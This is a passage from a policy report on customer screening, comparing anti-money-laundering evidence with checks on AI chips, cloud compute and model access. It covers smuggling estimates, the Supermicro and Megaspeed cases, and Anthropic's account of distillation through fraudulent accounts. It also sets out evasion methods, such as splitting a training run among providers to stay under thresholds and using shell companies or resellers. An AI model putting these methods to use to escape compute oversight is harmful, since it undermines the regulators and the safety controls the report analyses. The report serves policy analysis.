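Countries under evaluation detected 31% more money-laundering cases than the others. But the researchers found no measurable change in corruption, fraud, human trafficking, drug prices or overdoses. They caution that four years may be too short, that crime data are unreliable, and that better detection can make crime appear to rise even as deterrence reduces it. The results are good evidence that FATF pressure increases enforcement, but the effect on crime remains uncertain.

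Studies of individual banks and customers have found clearer effects. In research on Colombia cited by Fracassi and colleagues, stricter enforcement reduced criminal entities' deposits. Gao et al. (2022) found that when American banks applied laxer reporting standards, local crime increased. Gao et al. inferred the banks' standards from statistical patterns because they could not observe them directly. They then used banks' exposure to shale development as a natural experiment to test whether the banks' incentives were the cause.

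Gao et al. also found that less profitable banks tended to have laxer standards yet filed more reports. A bank that needs the money may accept more criminal customers, whose suspicious transactions then lead to more reports. A regulator that judged banks by how many reports they filed could therefore mistake lax screening for effective screening.

Launderers may switch to another bank or country when one becomes stricter, which could explain why there are local effects but no national one. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that successful national rules might not reduce crime worldwide for this reason, but they do not measure how much activity moves. Noise in the crime data could also explain the difference.

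### What does screening cost?

Estimates of direct compliance spending worldwide range from $200 billion to $400 billion a year. Fracassi and colleagues take that range from a survey published by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so benefits from attention to the problem. Pol uses a figure of $300 billion and concludes that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money recovered.

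That ratio is not a full comparison of costs and benefits because it leaves out deterrence and help with other investigations. Some of the spending may also pay for checks that banks would make anyway to protect themselves from fraud. Still, given the ratio, supporters of the system bear the burden of showing that its other benefits are large. Judge and Kashyap (2024) observe that the American rules have received very little public or academic debate, despite their expense and their effect on people's access to financial services.

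Screening harms some lawful customers when banks close or refuse their accounts, a practice bankers call de-risking. Regulators tell banks to judge each customer individually but may fine them for keeping one who is too risky. Sharman reports that banks have tended to respond by dropping whole classes of customers, such as businesses that send migrants' earnings home. A small money-transfer company that has done nothing wrong may still bring in too little revenue to justify a careful investigation.

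Whole countries can lose access too. Global Anticorruption Blog notes that financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain low-income countries to reduce risk, and that South Sudan has had more difficulty obtaining international finance because it cannot meet FATF's recommendations.

Stricter rules also affect businesses that keep their accounts. The Colombian study found that when criminal deposits fell, banks lent less to unrelated companies. Other research cited by Fracassi and colleagues found that strict American enforcement shifted lending from smaller banks to larger ones. Fracassi and colleagues estimate that after a FATF evaluation, cross-border trade fell by about 4% and foreign direct investment rose by about 8%. Some of the lost trade may have been a cover for laundering, so the drop may not be entirely harmful. The extra investment may have come from companies that trusted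 a better-regulated financial system.

It is doubtful that fines make banks take the rules seriously. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, regulators have fined virtually every large American and western European bank for violations, and research has found that large fines, if anything, raise share prices. Investors may be relieved that a case is over, or may have expected a larger fine. Either way, a fine that doesn't lower the share price is unlikely to persuade managers to turn away profitable customers.

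### Which findings apply to a market with few, large customers?

The banks' insensitivity to risk is less worrying for the largest cloud contracts. A bank may have millions of customers, but few developers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Findley and his colleagues tested the routine answers banks send to unknown companies, whereas a cloud company negotiating over tens of thousands of chips has time to meet the customer's managers, ask how they will pay and find out what they plan to build. The experiments are more relevant to customers who rent smaller amounts online, especially if a developer divides its work among many accounts.

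Shell companies are a problem for cloud companies as well as banks. If a developer can get an anonymous company by emailing about ten formation agents, the company's incorporation papers are weak evidence of who owns it. A cloud company would have to trace the money and identify the people who give the instructions. With only a few large customers, it could afford to do this.

The finding that banks ignored a customer's size probably does not apply to compute providers. The largest company in the experiment had a turnover of $30 million over several years, which would be tiny compared with a contract for a frontier training cluster. A single customer might provide much of a small cloud company's revenue, and the company might lose its own financing if that customer left. The evidence from less profitable American banks suggests that regulators should watch such providers most closely.

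Reports should also be more useful if they concern a few dozen customers instead of millions of transactions, because officials could read them all. But a law that punished providers only for failing to report would still encourage them to file reports just to protect themselves. Regulators could reduce this by specifying what to report, such as any customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing and whose owner the provider cannot identify.

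Detection may also be easier to measure in computing than in banking. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, but chip makers know roughly how many advanced processors they have sold, and cloud companies have reliable records of how much computing each customer used. A regulator could use these figures to estimate what share of large-scale computing went to customers whose owners it knew. Smuggled chips would leave a gap, but the estimate would still be much firmer than any estimate of the share of criminal money seized.

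Displacement and de-risking remain serious problems. A developer that one provider refuses may go to another, possibly in a country with weaker rules. Providers might also find it cheaper to reject every customer from certain countries than to investigate each one, much as banks did with money-transfer companies. A lawful start-up with foreign founders that is refused this way could suffer more than a shop that loses its bank account, because fewer providers can supply a large cluster.

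A screening system for AI would also have less room for error, because one missed training run could be the most dangerous violation of the year, whereas missing one launderer barely changes the total amount of laundering. Such violations may be so rare that regulators would learn almost nothing from conviction statistics about whether screening works. They could instead borrow the researchers' method and send test customers with suspicious ownership to cloud companies, then check which companies ask the right questions.

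## How well has screening worked for AI chips, cloud services and models?

Banks have screened customers for decades, but AI suppliers began only recently, and most of the evidence about them comes from discovered violations. These cases can show how a check failed, but not how many violations went unnoticed or how many buyers gave up because they expected the seller to ask questions. The best data are on chips smuggled to China, where researchers have tried to estimate the number of unnoticed violations.

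### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

The first widely used estimate of AI chip smuggling came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers extrapolated from a few known cases. They simulated smugglers who use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers, and smugglers who set up a working cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk from manufacturers and send some of them on to China.

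CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on sale in China, across three online marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, but CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, also covers 2025. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of that year, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. The table compares the two studies with one by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

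| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents through 2025 | Not covered | 452,000 | 660,000 |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. First, it listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles a year and added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

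These figures are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting sales in China. Epoch AI also had to assume what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of about 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. If investigators know of 100,000 diverted chips, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of 1 million, while a rate of 80% implies 125,000.

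Two contested cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI's model allows that no chips may have gone to China in Megaspeed's case.

Trade records offer a more independent check. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and importers there have less reason to hide them. But customs offices also classify goods differently, so the gap does not prove that every server missing from Malaysia's records held a restricted chip. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit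 trade, concluded from Chinese government records that universities and research institutions were probably among the users of restricted Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's. Even if nearly all of a chip company's customers obey the law, its sales to the rest could therefore be enough to undermine the export controls.

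### Why did Supermicro's checks fail?

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and secretly sent a large number of them to China. They allegedly sent at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

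Sun pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

The defendants allegedly gave Supermicro false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the final user. The main warning sign was the size of the orders, since the company had nowhere near enough space to store or run so many servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that Supermicro's compliance staff held shipments and began audits as the purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged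 a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space.

When Supermicro audited the customer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed the auditors thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The Justice Department credits the FBI and the Commerce Department with the investigation but does not say in its announcement who first noticed the diversion.

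If the allegations are true, Supermicro's staff saw the right red flag, but screening failed because people with a stake in the sales had enough influence to weaken the inquiry. TD Bank had a similar problem when its own employees helped money launderers. Having an auditor whom the sales managers could not choose check that the servers actually ran would have helped more than asking the customer more questions.

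### An order that fell through

Checks seem to have worked better in a case that prosecutors in Georgia announced the same month. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English, an American, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company. He said he was acting for a business in Thailand and signed a certificate that the servers would not go to China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a license for China, and English and two partners planned to send them there.

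English paid more than $20 million in January 2024. When he and the seller discussed its compliance review by email, English asked the seller to include his two partners. The seller replied that one partner's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai business was on the email. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the final user in Thailand. The sale did not go through, and neither did a second order that English tried to place for another Thai company that April. He and his partners are presumed innocent unless convicted.

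The signed certificate did little to protect the seller, because anyone willing to smuggle chips is probably willing to sign a false statement. Two companies helped by looking beyond the paperwork. The customer also carelessly included his Chinese partner on the email, and a smuggler who avoided that mistake might have got further.

The public knows about this failed order only because prosecutors charged the people behind it more than two years later. A seller that refuses a suspicious order usually leaves no public record. The published cases therefore omit many of screening's successes and failures, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

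The government's resources also affect how many failures come to light. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably earned about $140 million from just three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. A rise in prosecutions might mean that screening was getting worse, or only that BIS had hired more investigators.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The Megaspeed case is less settled, because nobody has been charged with diverting its chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's inspectors counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

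Nvidia first told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. It later said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but didn't say how many chips were there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave US officials a list of eight data-center operators it had visited, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

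The government appears to have been suspicious before Nvidia acted. News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026) summarizes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while watching for diverted chips. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list the next month. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

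BIS did not add Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm at the centre of the Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that four other departments had wanted the listing for months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired a US law firm to oversee a count of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

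Megaspeed still obtained Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. Malaysian trade records show that it imported 17,544 of Nvidia's newer chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. The records do not identify the seller, so they do not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. But they suggest that a chip designer's refusal to sell has limited effect if server makers or distributors keep supplying the customer. An Entity List entry goes further because it binds the designer, server makers and distributors.

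Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the case before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had long denied that smugglers were taking the company's advanced chips to China, but he now said he believed they were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He pointed to a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build them into computers. But he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

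The two positions are compatible if Nvidia did not know about the smuggling while it was still selling. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of the government's investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later learned Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers.

BIS tells exporters to resolve red flags like these before going ahead with a sale. Nvidia says it asked the US government whether it had to cut off Megaspeed and was told it did not. That answer would make it harder to show that Nvidia was aware of a high probability of smuggling, though it would not excuse Nvidia if it had facts that the officials lacked. Nvidia's liability depends largely on when it learned of Megaspeed's resistance and how much it sold afterward.

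One senator told Huang she could not tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The law treats these very differently. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately avoiding the facts, but a poor inspection could still be negligent. Senators also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive. As in the Supermicro case, it matters whether the staff who check a customer are independent of colleagues with an interest in keeping that customer's business.

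### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer may not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data center in Indonesia. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the servers containing the chips for about $100 million. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a local company, Datasection.

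Neither Chinese company could have imported these chips without a license, but both arrangements appear to have been lawful at the time. Better screening would not have changed their legality. Any provider that checked would have found that the Pentagon had put Tencent on a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, but the listing did not prohibit providers from renting chips to Tencent.

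These cases reflect a gap in the law rather than a failure of screening, which occurs when the law forbids a provider to serve a customer and the provider does not find out who the customer is. Politicians often treat the two as one problem. Senator Tim Scott, for example, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" together in his opening statement at the Nvidia hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A regulator who made the same mistake might respond to lawful rentals by demanding more identity documents, which would have little effect until the law restricted the rentals.

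Cloud access may have mattered more than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). Most of this comes from domestic companies and from chips that Chinese users rent through the cloud, while smuggled chips and legal imports account for less. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include rented chips.

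There is much less evidence on whether cloud companies can detect a customer they are forbidden to serve, such as a front for a military-intelligence agency. Few such cases are public, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. An inspector might notice that a smuggled server is missing, whereas a data center looks the same whether or not its customer is disguised. The November 2026 rule on remote access will make such screening far more important, but it is too new to have produced any results.

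### False accounts at model providers

Model providers face a different problem, because many of the customers they want to keep out can do a lot of damage with small purchases. A developer can send a leading model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers often lawfully distill their own models, but the leading American laboratories forbid customers to use the technique to build competing models, and some also refuse to serve China.

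In February 2026, Anthropic gave the most detailed account of such copying. It said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax held more than 13 million of these. The developers had reached Claude through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

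These figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker might have in a few months, so checks on each account would have found little suspicious. Anthropic detected the copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and used technical data to trace some of the activity to particular laboratories. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. Monitoring worked better here than the checks at sign-up, but only after the developers had collected a great many answers.

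In a memo to a House committee that month, OpenAI similarly accused people linked to DeepSeek of evading its restrictions by using intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. Both companies had reasons to publicize the problem, since they compete with the developers they accused and Anthropic used its findings to argue for strict export controls. The figures are also hard for outsiders to check, because the companies know more about their own accounts than anyone else does.

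In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a verification process for businesses that want to use its most advanced models through its API. Someone from the business must show a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one business every 90 days. This limit makes it hard to open thousands of verified accounts, but a reseller with one verified account can still serve many hidden customers.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other places where it does not offer its services, wherever they operate. This closed a gap for foreign subsidiaries. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns each customer, which banks have struggled to do even with a legal duty to ask. After discovering the fraudulent accounts, Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because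 the resellers had exploited those most often.

These are private rules, so a customer who evades them breaks a contract but not necessarily a law. Each laboratory decides whom to exclude and how thoroughly to check. Anthropic says the resellers reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms as well as through Anthropic's own interface. A laboratory that checks its direct customers carefully will therefore miss some of the people using its model unless those platforms also check their customers.

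## What screening duties have been proposed for AI suppliers?

Anthropic and OpenAI screen their customers voluntarily and can relax the checks at any time. Since 2021, two presidents, the California legislature and several groups of researchers have proposed making screening compulsory, mostly for compute providers. Most of these proposals would help a government identify who is renting computing power, but would do much less to reveal whether a developer is obeying a safety law.

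### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government adapt banks' customer checks to cover the few companies able to train a frontier model. The duty to check would fall mainly on cloud companies. The paper leaves open whether the duty should also cover chip sellers and companies that train models on their own machines.

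A provider would have to check any customer whose total computing passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which they said cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. The government would review the threshold regularly and might lower it if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

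For a customer above the threshold, the provider would do the following:

1. Identify the company, its directors and senior managers, and its beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as banks.
2. Check this information against government registers.
3. Ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
4. Watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
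5. Report the customer to the government if it matches an official "high-risk" profile.
6. Keep records of the customers it served and refused.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. The high-risk profile might include companies on the Entity List, companies with unclear funding, and anyone who asks for far more computing than the best current models need. Such large requests could give officials early warning of a jump in AI capabilities. Other criteria, such as a senior manager having a post at a research institute in a country of concern, might flag many lawful developers.

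Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or stop service, and to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations. They pointed out that banks largely ignored the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

Egan and Heim expected the new federal register of company owners to help expose shell companies, but that part of the plan became harder to carry out when FinCEN ended the reporting duty for American companies. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials investigate some customers directly, which is realistic when there are so few.

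### What can a bill reveal about a training run?

Suppose a developer rents 25,000 chips to train a model that needs 10^26 operations. Each chip performs an average of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The provider can estimate the length of the run as follows:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 25,000 chips = about 116 days

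Heim and colleagues estimate 60,000 chips for 90 days, which is nearly twice as many chip-days, because they assume each chip does only about half as much useful work.

A provider's billing records are enough for this calculation. Egan and Heim expect customers to negotiate orders of this size in advance, so the provider could finish its checks before the run starts. For customers who add computing gradually, they propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the warnings in this example would come on about days 58 and 93. A provider that waited until the customer reached the threshold would begin its checks just as the customer finished the model.

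The same computing bill could come from training one large model, training ten smaller ones, or running a finished chatbot for millions of users. Even a developer that builds only one model uses some of its computing for experiments. Egan and Heim say the total may be two to four times what the final training run needs, so a bill for 10^26 operations might correspond to a model trained with a quarter of that. Billing data therefore set an upper limit on how much computing went into training a model, but they don't show whether the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities or what any tests found.

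A developer can also divide the work among providers. If it used three in sequence, for about 39 days each, every provider would record only a third of the operations. But each would see a customer using 25,000 chips at once, so Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate of computing as well as the total. If the developer instead used four providers at the same time, with 6,250 chips each, every provider would see a quarter of both the rate and the total, too little to trigger even the 50% warning.

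Splitting a run this way makes training less efficient, since training works best on chips with fast connections to each other. Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. This argument works well for large leaps in computing power, but a developer could hide a run only slightly above the threshold by splitting it between two providers.

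Providers could catch more training runs split between them by comparing customer lists, but competitors that exchange such information may breach antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on this. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A developer could still avoid detection by using a different shell company with each provider.

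### Four roles for compute providers

Egan and Heim's scheme is mostly about checking customers' identities and keeping records. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described a wider set of roles for providers and assessed whether they had the technology for each.

| Role | What the provider does | Technical feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the developer's model and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic thieves, but not against state-backed hackers |
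| Record keeper | Stores information about customers and their use of computing | High, since providers already collect most of it |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much computing it uses | Likely for large customers, but checking training data or safety tests requires access to the customer's code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off service | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for a single model |

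While a record keeper can store its data until an official asks for them, a verifier has to compare what the customer says with what the machines are doing. For example, if a developer declares that it is training several small models, the provider would check whether network traffic and chip use look more like one large run. If they do, it would ask the developer to explain and might tell the regulator.

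Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement. A regulator might order a provider to cut off a customer because of intelligence the provider has never seen. A provider that finds a violation might only have to report it, leaving the regulator to decide what happens next. Before providers could act as enforcers, the government would need to say when a developer may use large-scale computing and create a process for appeals.

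### What has the government tried?

Official proposals have mostly asked providers to identify customers and keep records.

| Measure | Customers covered | What triggers the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign | Opening or keeping a cloud account | Apparently in force, but without a final rule to carry it out |
| Cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Foreign | Training a large model, or opening an account with a foreign reseller | Revoked in January 2025 |
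| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | Foreign | Any cloud account, with an extra report on large training runs | Apparently still a proposal |
| Customer checks in California's SB 1047 (2024) | Foreign and domestic | Using enough computing to train a covered model | Vetoed in 2024 |

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who could rent American servers, carry out an attack and move to new servers before investigators identified them.

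President Biden's Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) extended this approach to AI. Cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make foreign resellers check their own customers.

The order's interim test for such a model had a large gap, because it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster would need 100,000 of the chips in the example above to reach that speed, and at 40% of its peak it could finish the run in 29 days. A foreign developer that rented 25,000 of the chips could have finished the same run in about four months without triggering a report, unless the chips belonged to a larger connected cluster. The department had the power to change the test.

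### The 2024 proposed rule

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule with two main duties, which differed greatly in scope.

The first was a customer identification program for every cloud account, even a free trial. Providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all customers, but verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The duty had no minimum amount of computing, so a small business in Brazil that rented one server would need the same kind of check as a foreign AI laboratory. Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Each year they would tell the department how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

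Limiting verification to foreigners gives them a reason to pose as Americans. A foreign developer could set up an American company, name a local front man as its owner and avoid the stricter check. The department asked the public whether the information it planned to require would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

Under the second duty, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign customer training a large AI model of concern. The report would name the customer and its owners and give the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model from theft, but not whether it had tested the model's safety. In the 116-day example, the department would learn of the run with about 100 days left.

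The department's illustrations show how far this duty would reach:

- An American company that invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model.
- A contract for a smaller model becomes reportable if the plans change after training begins.
- If a company trains a model on machines in someone else's building, that company must report, not the landlord.

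The rule expressly banned aiding and abetting, as well as "permitting, approving, or otherwise supporting" acts that the department had prohibited. The AI safety laws of California and New York contain nothing similar. The rule was less clear about what a provider must know. Its text used export-control law's definition of knowledge, which requires awareness of a high probability. But the accompanying explanation described a violation as failing to report a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about, which is closer to negligence.

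The Department of Commerce also proposed powers to restrict cloud accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, in response to cyberattacks. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply. Such restrictions might disrupt hackers who kept returning to American servers, but the developer in the example would finish its model two months before the provider had to act.

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule's effects on businesses and privacy. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The department appears not to have finalized or withdrawn it since.

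The department could probably still finish the identity checks, the part of the rule that has least to do with AI, but it would now need a new legal basis for the training reports, which depended on Order 14110. The identity checks come from Order 13984, which relies on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. A presidential report in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13* calls that emergency "continuing". In June 2025, President Trump amended the order that declared the emergency instead of ending it (Federal Register, 2025).

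### SB 1047's customer checks

California's SB 1047 would have covered American customers too. Until 2027, according to the National Law Review, it would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost threshold would have made coverage depend on the price of computing. The run in the example uses about 69 million chip-hours, so the bill would have covered it at $2 an hour (about $139 million in total) but not at $1.40 (about $97 million).

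Operators of computing clusters would have needed written procedures for any customer that used enough computing to train such a model. They would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, and show their records to the state's Attorney General on request. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using for training.

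This would have given operators the means to enforce the law, but the bill did not require them to check whether customers were following its safety rules. It also had the same gap as Order 14110. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis defines a computing cluster by the same peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, so an operator with only 25,000 of the example's chips would have had no duty to check any customers.

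AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists the bill as defunct. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, put safety duties on developers but left out SB 1047's customer checks.

### Proposals since 2025

Since Executive Order 14110 ended, federal proposals on cloud computing have focused on foreign access to chips, as in the remote-access bills and the November 2026 export rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a broader scheme that would cover large customers of every nationality.

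The Trump administration has preferred cooperation with American developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. It does not require a license, and the review is voluntary. A developer that refuses therefore breaks no law, and a cloud company has no violation to look for.

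These schemes mostly leave out model providers. Egan and Heim concentrated on training. The 2024 proposed rule covered services on which customers can run software of their choice, which would not normally include access to a finished model through an interface. A model provider would therefore have had no duty under the proposed rule to find out who was behind false accounts like those Anthropic discovered.

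Heim and colleagues suggest that future thresholds could also depend on how a developer deploys a model, including the number of users, the model's internet access and its ability to act without close supervision. These factors would be more useful than training compute for deciding which model providers should screen their customers. The government can also restrict a model directly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order can cut off all users at once, including lawful users who could keep their access under customer checks.

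### Developers that own their data centers

Rules for cloud companies work best when the developer rents from someone else. When Google trains a model in its own data center, no outside supplier can review or refuse the order. The proposed rule would not have required a report on that training run, because it covered only transactions with foreign customers.

Order 14110 partly filled this gap. It required developers to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models, wherever the training took place, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. Both duties ended with the order. While they applied, a developer that owned 25,000 of the chips in the example would not have had to report the cluster, because its peak speed would have been a quarter of the threshold.

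The safety laws of California and New York still apply to developers that own their machines, but the states lack an independent source of information to check those developers' reports. Reports may also be unreliable when a cloud company has invested in its customer. The company gains if the customer makes rapid progress, so Heim and colleagues warn that the two may have an incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

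Records of chip sales could supply some of the missing evidence. Heim and colleagues mention a registry in which companies would report sales and transfers of advanced chips. If it showed that a developer owned 25,000 chips, an inspector could ask how the developer had used the 2.9 million chip-days they provide every 116 days. The registry would not record that use. Egan and Heim thought covering chip sellers and in-house computing would probably require new legal authority.

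### Can a provider tell whether its customer obeys the law?

A California developer with well-known founders, openly identified American owners and money from a pension fund would pass every identity check described above. If it then released its model without the safety report that SB 53 requires, the cloud company could not detect the violation from its file on the developer's owners.

Egan and Heim hoped that identity checks could become a basis for safety checks. Leading AI companies had at the time made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. If those commitments became law, cloud companies could ask customers to confirm their compliance. Heim and colleagues give a more specific example, in which a provider would refuse to supply computing above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government of the training run.

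Such proof is easy to check because it is a single document and a regulator can confirm that it is genuine. Some duties under the state laws would also leave public evidence. A provider could see whether a large developer had published a safety framework or appeared on New York's list of developers that have filed ownership statements. It would struggle to tell whether the developer was following its framework, which would require internal records, or to detect an unreported safety incident.

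A provider that checks a developer only before training begins cannot detect that the developer released the model months later without a required report. To find that violation, the provider would have to check again, and by then the developer might be running the model on another company's machines.

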